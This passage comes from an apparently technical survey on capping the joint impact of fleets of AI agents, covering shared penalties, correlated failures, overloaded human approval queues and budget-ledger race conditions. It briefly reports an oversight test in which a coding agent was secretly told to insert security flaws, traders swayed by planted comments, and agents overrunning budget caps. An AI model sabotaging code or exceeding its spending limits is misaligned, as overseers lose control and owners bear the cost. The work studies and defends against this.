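However, this baseline could penalize the fleet just for running. Armstrong and Levinstein would allow a whole county's electricity use on their list of readings, provided the AI's own use is too small to stand out from normal variation. One copy might meet that condition, but 10,000 copies together might not. The builder would have to remove such readings from the list or allow for the fleet's normal effect on them.

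Another approach is to require every new agent to have the same penalty as its creator. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an objective with five parts in strict order of importance. A version of attainable utility preservation comes fourth, just above the task, and any agent created by another must inherit all five parts unchanged. Nayebi proves limits on how often such an agent would take an irreversible step, even if it has learned the five parts imperfectly. The work is purely theoretical, and the objective does not measure the agents' combined impact. Inheritance would stop a copy from creating a helper with no penalty, but the 150 pumping copies could all inherit the same penalty and still ruin the aquifer.

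### Whether a small push from each copy is enough

A defender of separate penalties could reply that they are still worth having. If each copy can change the world only a little, no single copy can cause a disaster by suddenly becoming more capable, and people have more time to notice where the copies' combined effects are leading.

For some measures, limiting each copy's impact does limit the fleet's. If a builder switches on N copies one at a time, the forecast changes by some amount Rₖ when copy k joins the k − 1 copies already running. With Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the difference between "all on" and "all off" can't exceed R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N, because these steps make up the whole change. If no step is larger than b, the fleet's impact is at most N × b. To keep the impact of 1,000 copies to at most 0.1, the builder could set b at 0.0001.

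However, each copy has to stay within b no matter how many others are running. In the aquifer example, the 101st of the 150 steps does all the damage and the others change nothing. A copy that checks only the case where 149 others are running will find no impact and conclude that it is within its limit. Checking every case would reveal the problem, but a copy that had to obey the limit in every case could never pump, because it might be the 101st. An allowance as small as 0.0001 could also rule out useful work.

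### Training robots on a joint penalty

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, measured robots' joint harm directly and trained the robots to reduce it. They studied robots that do no harm alone but cause side effects together. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves may block a narrow corridor that people need.

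The model represents the robots' work as a decentralized Markov decision process, in which several agents choose their own actions and what happens next depends only on the present situation and those actions. Each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own actions, but all the robots share one penalty for side effects. The model is also lexicographic, meaning that the objectives are strictly ranked, with the task first. A robot uses the penalty only to choose among actions that are good enough for the task.

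The method has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best way to do its own task, ignoring side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for what the robots would do together.
3. If the penalty is above a set tolerance, a second central program divides it among the robots according to blame.
4. The robots plan again, with the task first and their share of the penalty second.

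To assign blame, the program asks how far each robot could have reduced the joint penalty by changing only the features that matter to the side effect, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Let P be the present penalty, Pᵢ the lowest penalty robot i could have achieved in this way, and P* the highest penalty possible in any situation. Each robot gets a raw score of

bᵢ = ½ (P* + ε + P − Pᵢ)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Robot i then pays P × bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ. Suppose P* is 10 and two robots have a joint penalty of 8. The first could have reduced it to 2 and the second only to 6. Their raw scores are 8 and 6, so they pay about 4.6 and 3.4.

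This formula would also assign 1/150 of the damage to each of the 150 pumping copies. No copy can reduce the damage alone, so they all get the same raw score. Unlike the Shapley value, this formula would give a copy the same penalty even if it stopped while the other 149 kept pumping, so the copy would have no reason to stop.

The experiments avoid this problem because their penalty has no sharp threshold. It grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, so each additional robot adds to the penalty, but less than the one before. If the penalty is proportional to log(N + 1) for N robots, removing one of two robots reduces it by about 37%, and removing one of 150 reduces it by about 0.13%.

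Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in three simulated settings: underwater robots that carry chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots that must keep food away from garbage bins, and the warehouse. They compared it with three alternatives. In one, the robots ignored side effects. Another used difference rewards, which penalize a robot by comparing the joint penalty with what it would be if that robot had behaved differently. The third, from *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), trains one agent to give some weight to the welfare of others, whose behavior is fixed.

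The blame method had the lowest penalties in all three settings, with only half the robots changing their plans. Tests with 25 robots suggested that changing the plans of only the robots with the most blame was enough. With 100 robots, the basic version took about 4 minutes to compute plans for the underwater setting, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen.

They also used two real robots to test a version that learns to predict penalties in new situations. The robots worked in a space where they couldn't avoid every side effect.

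| Method, with two real robots | States with a side effect |
|---|---|
| Ignoring side effects | 40.33% |
| Difference rewards | 38.86% |
| Considerate rewards | 46.83% |
| Blame assignment, with learned predictions | 10.33% |

In a related study, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) had the robots coordinate with their neighbors (*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*). A graph shows which small groups can cause a side effect together. One robot in each group keeps a table of the group's expected penalties, and the robots exchange messages to find a good combination of actions. The researchers tested the method on teams of four to seven simulated robots that pushed boxes or painted corridors. The side effects were loud noise when robots pushed boxes together on some floors, and getting in people's way when two robots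 painted the same corridor.

With six box-pushing robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects. Dividing each joint penalty equally within the group, without any communication, removed about 50%, so much of the benefit didn't require communication. The largest reduction was 90%, with seven robots, but those robots gave up an average of 36% of the value of their main tasks.

Neither method would scale easily to the aquifer. Choudhury and colleagues assume that only a few robots interact at a time, but all 150 pumps interact through the same water. A table for that group would need about 10^45 entries, one for each combination of actions. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method handles more robots, but it needs a central monitor that sees the whole system.

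Both studies also assume that someone can supply the joint penalty. In the first, the monitor gets a model of the side effects from its designers or from human feedback. In the second, people approve or reject joint actions, and the software learns from this feedback, which is assumed to be free of errors. An owner can't provide a model of, or feedback about, a harm they haven't thought of, although impact penalties were originally meant to address unforeseen harm. The robots also have to accept their share of the penalty, without trying to shift blame to one another or building a second robot to avoid it.

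The order of the objectives matters too. The robots put their tasks first, so side effects can remain even after every robot has changed its plans. That may be acceptable when the harm is noise or a blocked corridor, and Choudhury and colleagues explicitly exclude catastrophic side effects. A fleet limit would have to reverse the order, as Nayebi's proposal does.

### Penalties for language-model agents

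Some of these ideas have reached language-model agents, but only one agent at a time. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models. Each overseer scores the proposed action a and a cautious fallback action a₀. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores:

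Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own score. The software adjusts the weight λ after every action by adding η(ℓ − α), so nobody has to guess the right value. ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the owner will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η and α both at 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one action in ten is harmful, which is the target rate.

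One test of the penalty used a Claude model in a text-based adventure game. With a target of 10%, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty. Another test used a coding agent that had secret instructions to insert a security flaw into some of its work. With a 10% target, flawed code got through in 9.7% of 300 tasks, down from 55.0%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 29.0% to 15.3%.

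The method controls the rate of violations, so the total harm still grows with the number of copies. If 1,000 copies each take 100 actions a day with a 10% violation rate, there will be 10,000 violations a day. Overman and Bayati also assume that the fallback action is always harmless. In the aquifer example, a copy that falls back to doing nothing would still detect $300,000 of damage, because the other 149 are pumping. Its λ would keep rising until the copy stopped working altogether, and the damage would continue.

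No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a fleet of language-model agents with a penalty for their joint side effects. Several papers divide a team's task reward among such agents, which is a similar calculation. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to produce training signals, and argues against treating every step after a mistake as wrong, since a later agent may be trying to repair it. *COSAC* (2026) credits each agent in a sequence for its own contribution and for its effect on the agents that follow. One earlier way of correcting for such effects becomes exponentially noisier as the number of agents grows, which would be a serious problem for a fleet of 1,000.

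A builder can't simply reuse these methods to penalize harm. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards an agent by the difference between the team's result and the result without that agent. An agent that adds nothing gets no reward, which discourages it from leaving the work to the others. Applied to the aquifer, the same formula would give each of the 150 copies a penalty of zero, because removing any one copy would not have changed the result.

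## Allowing for faults that all copies share

A limit sized for average behavior can fail badly when many copies make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose each of the 1,000 purchasing agents has a 1% chance each day of wasting its full $100 cap, perhaps by paying a forged invoice. On an average day, 10 copies do this and the company loses $1,000, a tenth of the $10,000 it will accept. Losses reach $10,000 only if 100 copies fail on the same day. That practically never happens if copies fail independently, but it could happen every couple of weeks if they tend to fail together.

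### How much the number of failures varies

Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i acts harmfully on a given day and 0 otherwise, and let p be the chance that Xᵢ is 1. The variance of Xᵢ, its average squared distance from its mean, is p(1−p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The covariance of each pair is then ρp(1−p).

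The variance of the total number of failures, A, is the sum of the N separate variances and the N(N−1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders:

Var(A) = Np(1−p) + N(N−1)ρp(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this formula to explain why agents that reason alike can overload a shared resource. For the purchasing agents, N is 1,000 and p is 0.01, so the mean is 10. If the copies are independent, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3. At ρ = 0.1, the term in brackets is 100.9, which raises the standard deviation to about 32. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 10. The mean is 10 in every case, so average losses don't show this wider spread.

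A larger fleet doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the variance by N² gives the variance of the share of copies that fail:

Var(A/N) = (1−ρ)p(1−p)/N + ρp(1−p)

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second stays the same.

| Copies | Average failures | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 (1.0% of the fleet) | 3.3 (3.3%) |
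| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 (0.3%) | 31.6 (3.2%) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 (0.1%) | 315 (3.1%) |

Two fleets with the same mean and standard deviation can have very different worst days. Suppose each has 1,000 copies, a mean of 10 failures a day and a correlation of 0.1. In the first fleet, a common fault occurs about one day in 11 and makes about 109 copies fail, for a loss of $10,900, and no copy fails on other days. In the second, about nine copies fail on an ordinary day, but roughly once in 991 days all 1,000 fail and the company loses $100,000. A limit three standard deviations above the mean would allow for 105 failures, which is slightly too few for the first fleet and far too few for the second. The builder therefore also has to find out how many copies a single fault can affect.

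### When every copy asks for help at once

Copies can also overload a safeguard that they share. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before going ahead. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion.

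SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, summarized a hearing on the incident in March 2026. More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Neither account gives the number of cars that stalled because they were waiting for a response, and Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote operators it had for each car.

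Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. After this outage, Waymo began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

The purchasing company could have the same problem if copies ask staff to approve unusual invoices. Suppose five employees take two minutes per request, so together they can handle 150 an hour. That is enough if 10 requests arrive in an hour. But if a large supplier changes its invoice format and all 1,000 copies ask at once, the last one waits 6 hours and 40 minutes. The company has to plan for these surges as well as for ordinary hours. It can let a purchase wait, whereas a car that waits in an intersection blocks traffic.

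### Agents that overload a shared resource

Mori and Johnson tested language-model agents on the El Farol bar problem, which is named for a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. In their version, three or four agents decided in each round whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it made no request when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents couldn't communicate, but they were told how many requests had been made in each of the last five to ten rounds. The researchers ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds each.

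If four agents share a resource with room for two, and each flips a coin to decide whether to use it, they will overload it in 5 of 16 rounds on average, or 31.25%. The smaller language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5%. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the experiments also varied the agents' personalities and the way the researchers added randomness.

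The agents' assigned personality had a large effect. In groups of three with capacity for only one request, agents told to be optimistic caused an overload in 89% of rounds. Cautious agents did so in 25%, about the same as agents that each randomly request a unit a third of the time.

Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents overloaded the resource because they drew similar conclusions from the same recent history. But when all the agents in a group had the same personality, their choices had almost no correlation from round to round. The optimists made requests in most rounds. Three agents that each independently make a request 80% of the time would overload the resource in about 90% of rounds.

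An estimate of ρ from a fleet's logs can miss faults that all copies share. The correlation measures whether copies depart from their usual behavior at the same time, so it can be close to zero even when the usual behavior is wrong in every copy. Logged errors may also look unrelated because the event that would trigger a shared fault hasn't happened yet. For example, every copy might be willing to accept a certain forged invoice that no fraudster has sent.

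### Traders that believe the same false report

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured correlations between the trades of different language models in a simulated financial market. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, then calculated how strongly the remainder was correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models.

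More capable models had more strongly correlated behavior, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each model appears in six of the pairs. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below about 0.010, however many were included.

The researchers then ran a market in which language models and random traders bought and sold one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were language models, so similar behavior is an advantage when the agents are right.

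In another version, every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

These simulations were small, with three runs per condition. The false comments included explicit instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test resembles an attack on a shared source of information more than ordinary bad news. The purchasing company would face a similar attack if someone put false prices into a database that all its copies consult.

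### The cost of a common shock

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies methods for measuring systemic financial risk to fleets of agents. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper presents only their own views. They chose the parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so the results show how the quantities are related but not how risky any real fleet is.

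In their basic model, each agent's harm has two parts. One comes from the agent's own errors and averages μ. The other comes from a common shock, such as a bad model update, which occurs with probability s and costs M per agent on average. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. If w is the share of cases that count as the worst, and s is no larger than w, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet is

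M × s/w + μ

In their example, M is 1, s is 3%, w is 5% and μ is 0.15. The worst 5% of cases include every case with a shock, so three in five of the worst cases have a shock. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an average harm of 0.18 over all cases. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Adding agents averages out their own errors but can't bring the expected shortfall below 0.75. Without the shock, it would fall to 0.15 as agents were added.

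Suppose ordinary mistakes cost the purchasing company $1 per copy per day, and on 3% of days a fault that all copies share costs another $20 per copy. With 1,000 copies, the company loses an average of $1,600 a day, but the worst 5% of days average $13,000. A day with the fault costs $21,000. If the company wants to stay within $10,000 every day, it has to plan for the $21,000 loss, because the $13,000 average includes some days without the fault.

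### Faults that spread from copy to copy

A fault can also start in one copy and spread, for instance through a note that other copies read and act on. Nagaraj and Lee describe the spread by a branching ratio, β, which is the average number of other agents that each affected agent passes the fault to. If each copy's notes reach 20 others and one in ten of those acts on a bad note, β is 2.

If β is below 1, the fault dies out after reaching a few agents. If it is above 1, the fault can spread to a large share S of the fleet, which satisfies

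S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The share is 31% at β = 1.2, 64% at 1.6 and about 80% at 2. A modest increase in how many copies read one another's notes can therefore spread a local problem to most of the fleet.

Dividing the fleet into isolated groups limits how far a fault can spread from one starting point. At β = 2, it can reach at most about 40% of the fleet if there are two groups, 20% if there are four and 10% if there are eight. With eight groups, about 100 of the company's 1,000 copies would fail, and their $100 caps would hold the loss to about $10,000. However, an attacker who plants a bad note in all eight groups can still reach 80% of the copies. These figures assume a very large fleet with random connections, so the threshold would differ in practice.

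The groups have to be isolated from each other in every way that a fault can travel. Giving each group its own credentials wouldn't be enough if all the copies still shared one message board. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the branching ratio is 0.8 for faults that spread through shared tools and credentials and 0.4 for those that spread when one agent persuades another. A fault that spread in only one of these ways would die out, but with both, the ratios sum to 1.2 and the fault can affect 31% of the fleet. The ratios add up only if an agent that another has persuaded can also spread the fault through tools, which the company should assume to be cautious.

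Isolation does not protect against a bad update that every group receives on the same day. The company can limit that harm by releasing updates in stages. If it gives new instructions to 100 copies first, and those copies waste their full caps, it loses $10,000. This works only if the fault becomes apparent before the other 900 copies get the same instructions, so a fault that appears only at the end of the month would still reach them.

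### Mixing different models

Running several models instead of one can make the largest losses from shared faults rarer, but it doesn't lower the average loss. Suppose each model independently has a fault on 1% of days that makes all its copies waste their full caps. With one model, the company loses $100,000 on those days, or $1,000 a day on average. With ten models and 100 copies of each, the average is the same, but the losses are usually smaller and more frequent. Exactly one model fails on about 9% of days, for a loss of $10,000, and two or more fail on about 0.4% of days.

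That calculation assumes that different models fail independently. Ross and colleagues set aside an agent's response to the price gap and divide the remaining variance in its behavior into a part shared by its model family, a part shared by all agents in the same environment, and a part unique to that agent. If these parts are 3, 2 and 5, the correlation is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 between two copies of one model and 2/10 = 0.2 between copies of two different models. In a large fleet split equally among ten models, the average correlation is about 0.23, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.2. Mixing models would not have removed the common error in the false-comments experiment, because every agent would still have read the same comments.

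Ross and colleagues argue that adding models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated behavior, since capability predicted the correlation and sharing a provider didn't. But their experiment compared different models from the same company rather than copies of one model, so it doesn't show that replacing some of 1,000 identical copies with another model would be useless.

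Nagaraj and Lee describe a shared risk that would remain even if every agent ran a different AI model. In this version of their mathematical model, each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to its own. The average harm in a large fleet is then μ/(1−λ). If λ is constant, the average is higher but there are no especially bad days, because the agents' own errors still average out. Bad days do occur if agents rely more on one another under stress. With μ = 0.15, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.6 on 3% of days raises the average harm on those days from 0.167 to 0.375. The expected shortfall for the worst 5% of days is then 0.292, compared with an average of 0.173 over all days.

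In the purchasing fleet, this could happen at the end of the financial year, if copies with urgent requests stopped comparing suppliers and relied on one another's notes. The risk would come partly from the shared deadline, and using different models wouldn't remove that risk. Nagaraj and Lee find that dividing the agents into separate groups helps, but the benefit grows slowly as groups are added. The gap between the expected shortfall and the average falls from 0.119 with one group to 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. Even this reduction requires each group to come under stress independently, which a company-wide deadline would prevent.

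Nagaraj and Lee call the increase in λ under stress a conjecture, because no experiment has tested it. The nearest evidence they cite is a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language-model agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human professionals. Instructions to maximize profit led the agents to follow one another more often in some situations. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that λ depends on the instructions, which the operator controls.

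### Choosing as if for all copies

A copy could also consider how the others will behave when it makes a decision. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which recommends treating responses as policies, applies similar reasoning to Claude's influence on people. Anthropic points out that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also wants Claude to see itself as "one (perhaps many)" of the "many hands" that people have needed to seize power illegitimately. If every copy refuses to help, anyone attempting this loses all of them at once, so correlated choices can also prevent harm.

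A purchasing agent that chooses as if for all copies would consider what happens if every copy in the same situation makes the same choice. Suppose an unfamiliar supplier offers goods worth $120 for $100, with a 5% chance that the offer is a fraud and the goods never arrive. For one copy, accepting has an expected gain of $14. If all 1,000 copies receive the offer and accept it, the expected gain is $14,000, but the company has a 5% chance of losing $100,000.

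A copy that considered the whole fleet could decline, ask a person, or accept at random with a probability of 7%. If every copy used the 7% rule, about 70 would buy, and the loss from a fraud would almost never exceed $10,000. The 150 irrigation copies could pump with a set probability for the same reason.

This approach depends on a good estimate of how many copies face the same choice. If only one copy received the offer, declining it would give up the $14 for little benefit. A shared fault may also affect the copies' reasoning. If they all mistake the fraudulent supplier for a trusted one, none of them has a reason to decline. So the company still needs a limit at the gateway, which doesn't depend on the copies' judgment.

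### Setting the spending limit

The company should limit the fleet's daily spending to $10,000/f, where $10,000 is its acceptable loss and f is the share of that spending that the worst common fault could waste.

| Share of spending the worst fault could waste | Fleet spending limit per day |
|---|---|
| 1% (the average error rate) | $1 million |
| 10% | $100,000 |
| 25% | $40,000 |
| 100% | $10,000 |

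Using the average error rate would allow 100 times as much spending as assuming that a fault could reach every copy. Isolated groups, staged updates and a mix of models can justify a value of f between the two, if each group also has its own spending limit. Otherwise, a faulty group that spends faster than the others could use up most of the shared budget. If f is 10%, for example, the company could have ten groups and let each spend up to $10,000 a day.

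Past losses are a poor guide to f. Nagaraj and Lee point out that f is the most important figure and the hardest to estimate, because an organization may have seen only one fleet-wide failure, or none. They recommend assuming a severe value and checking how much the result changes with other values. If the company has no good evidence that some copies would escape a common fault, it should set f at 100% and limit the fleet's spending to $10,000 a day.

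## Stopping copies from spending the same budget twice

Suppose the company sets its fleet limit at $10,000 a day and keeps one balance in the ledger for all 1,000 copies. Before each order, the gateway checks whether the balance covers the price, and it subtracts the price once the supplier confirms. This works for a single copy that places one order at a time, but copies that order at the same moment can spend the same money many times.

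### Fifty orders from a balance of $100

Late in the day the pool has $100 left, and 50 copies each want to place a $60 order.

| Time | What happens | Balance in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00:00 | The gateway reads the balance for each of the 50 copies | $100 |
| 4:00:01 | $60 is less than $100 every time, so the gateway sends all 50 orders | $100 |
| 4:00:05 | The first supplier confirms | $40 |
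| 4:00:06 | The other 49 suppliers confirm | −$2,900 |

The fleet has spent $3,000 from a balance of $100, although every check was correct when it was made. This is a race condition, an error that depends on timing. If each copy had waited for the previous order to be final, only one order would have gone through, so a test that runs one copy at a time can't reveal the problem.

The size of the overshoot has a simple bound. Call an action in flight from the moment the gateway reads the balance for it until the ledger contains its charge. Let K be the largest number of actions in flight at once, c the largest charge and B the limit. Now take the last action that passes the check. The ledger showed at most B in spending when the gateway read it, and any approved action missing from that figure was in flight. There were at most K of those, including the last one, so total spending is at most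 B + K × c. The overshoot is therefore at most

K × c

In the example, this is 50 × $60 = $3,000. The actual overshoot was $2,900, because $100 really was available.

The bound on the overshoot doesn't depend on the limit B, so lowering the limit doesn't reduce the overshoot. Slow bookkeeping increases it. If a fleet sends 10 orders a second and each confirmation takes 5 seconds, about 50 orders are unconfirmed at any time. If the company records charges only from the next morning's bank statement, all of the day's orders go unrecorded until then and the limit has no effect.

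Writing the limit into the copies' instructions wouldn't solve this. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, cites research in which language models often exceeded a tight budget stated in the prompt. Even if every copy obeyed its instructions, the copies could exceed the limit together, because each would rely on a balance that the other 49 were about to spend.

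### Reserving the money first

The solution is to set money aside before acting:

1. Estimate the most that the action could cost.
2. In one indivisible step, check that this amount fits within the limit and reserve it. If it doesn't fit, refuse the action.
3. Act.
4. Settle, by replacing the reservation with the actual charge.
5. Release whatever is left of the reservation to the pool.

*Pollard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling and replaying agents' work, gives the check in step 2 as a formula. With S for settled spending, R for all outstanding reservations, e for the new estimate and L for the limit, the ledger admits an action only if

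S + R + e ≤ L

In the example, S is $9,900 and R is zero when the 50 copies send their requests. The first request brings the total to $9,960 and succeeds. The second would bring it to $10,020, so the gateway refuses it and the 48 after it.

Step 2 is indivisible if nothing else can change the ledger between the check and the reservation. A programmer can ensure this with a lock, which makes other requests wait, or with a single database command that adds the $60 only if the result stays within the limit. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes an operating layer for agents, separates this kind of reservation from a "preflight" check, which rejects requests too large to fit but sets nothing aside. A preflight check is useful for rejecting such requests early, but 50 copies can all pass it at once.

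The lock should cover only step 2. If the gateway held it until the supplier confirmed, the copies would have to order one at a time, and at 30 seconds per order the whole fleet could place only two a minute. When several limits apply, such as $10,000 for the fleet and $100 for each copy, the ledger should check and reserve against all of them in the same step.

The bookkeeping is fast. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tested a ledger that tracks risk for a fleet of agents and found that making and confirming a reservation took a median of 2.6 microseconds. With 32 threads sharing one budget, the ledger still handled a few hundred thousand reservations a second. But it ran in memory on one machine, and a ledger that has to survive a restart must also write every reservation to disk.

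The gateway can return money to the pool only when it has confirmed that nobody can still spend it. In the payment protocol in *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a reservation becomes a charge as soon as the software hands the agent a signed payment, because the agent could then send it.

Sometimes the gateway never receives the actual charge. In its accounting tests, *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different machines, reserved $0.05 for each job. When a job reported a cost of $0.0321, the system charged that amount and released the rest, but it charged the full $0.05 for successful jobs that reported no cost. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) also kept the whole reservation for any call without a confirmed charge. Only 6 of 221 calls lacked one, but they made up two thirds of the upper bound on total spending.

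### The budget-safety theorem

In their budget-safety theorem, Wei and Xiong prove that if every reservation is indivisible, a task's committed spending never exceeds its budget, no matter how many agents share the task, how often they retry or how their actions are timed.

The proof takes a few lines. Let C be the committed spending and R the total of outstanding reservations. Both start at zero, so C + R ≤ B at the start. Only three events change them:

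- A reservation adds e to R, but only if C + R + e ≤ B.
- A settlement takes e out of R and adds the actual charge to C. The charge is at most e, so C + R doesn't rise.
- A release lowers R.

None of these events can push C + R above B, and they can't overlap because each is indivisible. R is never negative, so C can't exceed B either. (Wei and Xiong's own proof turns each reservation into an equal charge. A lower charge only leaves more room.)

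This also solves the case of the user who wanted one item and got two. If both purchasing agents must reserve from a shared budget of one item, the ledger approves the first request and rejects the second.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The check and the reservation are one step.
- All spending goes through the ledger.
- The ledger is available, and the gateway refuses orders when it can't reach it.
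- The ledger counts an order once even if the software sends it again after a lost reply, and treats an unknown outcome as spent until someone resolves it.
- The recorded charges are correct, and none exceeds its reservation.

The theorem also covers only one budget at a time. Wei and Xiong point out that someone who splits a goal into n tasks, each with a new budget of B, can spend n × B. If the company opened a separate $10,000 budget for each of 20 departments, the fleet could spend $200,000 without exceeding any of them. Their solution is a single budget for all the tasks, from which each task's budget is reserved.

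### Overruns in practice

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, using public reports filed between 2023 and 2026 about 21 software projects for building agents. The largest loss was about $2,150, for a single user. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented the overrun before a user paid for it.

The catalog has another 47 entries about missing budget controls and similar gaps. Of all 110 entries, Khan attributes 27 to agents that kept retrying and 11 to agents that delegated work to several others at once, the arrangement that leads to the race. These counts are rough because the two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately. Khan chose projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalog shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

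Khan then reproduced the race with three copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 that shared a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, and the versions with reservations set aside 31 units per call.

| Version | Cap | Calls per trial | Units spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget, locked reservations (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
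| Shared budget, locked reservations (Rust, shorter prompt) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Three separate shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Three separate shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

In the unlocked version, all three copies checked the budget before any had recorded a charge. With locked reservations, the second copy's reservation would have brought the total to 62, so the software rejected it. The separate shares of 20 were too small for a reservation of 31, so no copy could act.

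Khan set the model to choose its words without randomness, so the 30 trials were nearly identical. They show how the race works but are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. Khan also varied the cap and found that the unlocked version exceeded it only when the total for three calls was above the cap, so with a cap of 100, the faulty program would have passed every test.

The locked version may also have been stricter than necessary. After the first call settled at 23 units, 37 were free. That was enough to reserve 31 for a second call, which could have gone through if the refused copies had waited and tried again. A gateway should therefore let refused calls queue when outstanding reservations are likely to settle soon.

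Existing tools did poorly even with a single agent. Khan gave an agent a task that kept failing and set a cap of two cents. Each of five common setups exceeded the cap in all 30 of its trials. Some limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and the others checked the cost only after each call, when the money was already spent.

### A program that won't compile

A lock works only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan therefore wrote a version in which the faulty program doesn't compile, meaning it can't be turned into something a computer can run.

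Khan made the budget a value in the programming language Rust, with no way to duplicate it. A value in Rust has one owner, and a part of the program that hands the value over can no longer use it, so the same budget can't be spent twice. Spending uses up the old budget and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting uses up the parent budget and returns two smaller ones that add up to it.

Khan wrote the double-spending race in Rust in three ways: giving one budget to two copies, duplicating the budget, and reusing the parent budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three.

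This protects against forgetfulness but doesn't make the limit stricter. A Python program with correct locking kept within the cap just as well, and so did a four-line counter when there was only one agent. The protection works only within one program, so copies on different machines still need a shared ledger. Any code with permission to create new budgets can get around it. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalog is written in Rust.

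### One pool or separate shares

A builder can also avoid the race by giving each copy a share of the budget that only that copy may spend. No two copies then read the same balance, so they don't need a common lock. Wang applies this to helpers by subtracting each helper's limit from its parent's remaining budget, so an agent can't get more budget by creating more helpers.

A $10 share was already too small for a $60 order, and reservations make this problem worse because a share has to cover the estimate, not just the price. In one of Khan's trials, an agent with a budget of $0.05 completed 22 of 40 tasks for $0.0404, about $0.0018 each. It reserved $0.0104 per task, about 5.6 times the actual cost. The agent stopped with $0.0096 left, which was enough to pay for five more tasks but too little to reserve for one.

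When four agents shared a $0.05 pool, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, 23 in total. If the pool had been split into separate shares of $0.0125, each agent could have made only about two calls before the rest of its share was smaller than a reservation, for a total of about eight. In general, a shared pool can leave up to one reservation unspent, while N separate shares can leave up to N reservations unspent.

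Separate shares therefore suit fleets with few copies, steady demand and precise estimates. Demand in the purchasing fleet is too uneven for separate shares, so a pool with reservations is better.

### Careful and cheap estimates

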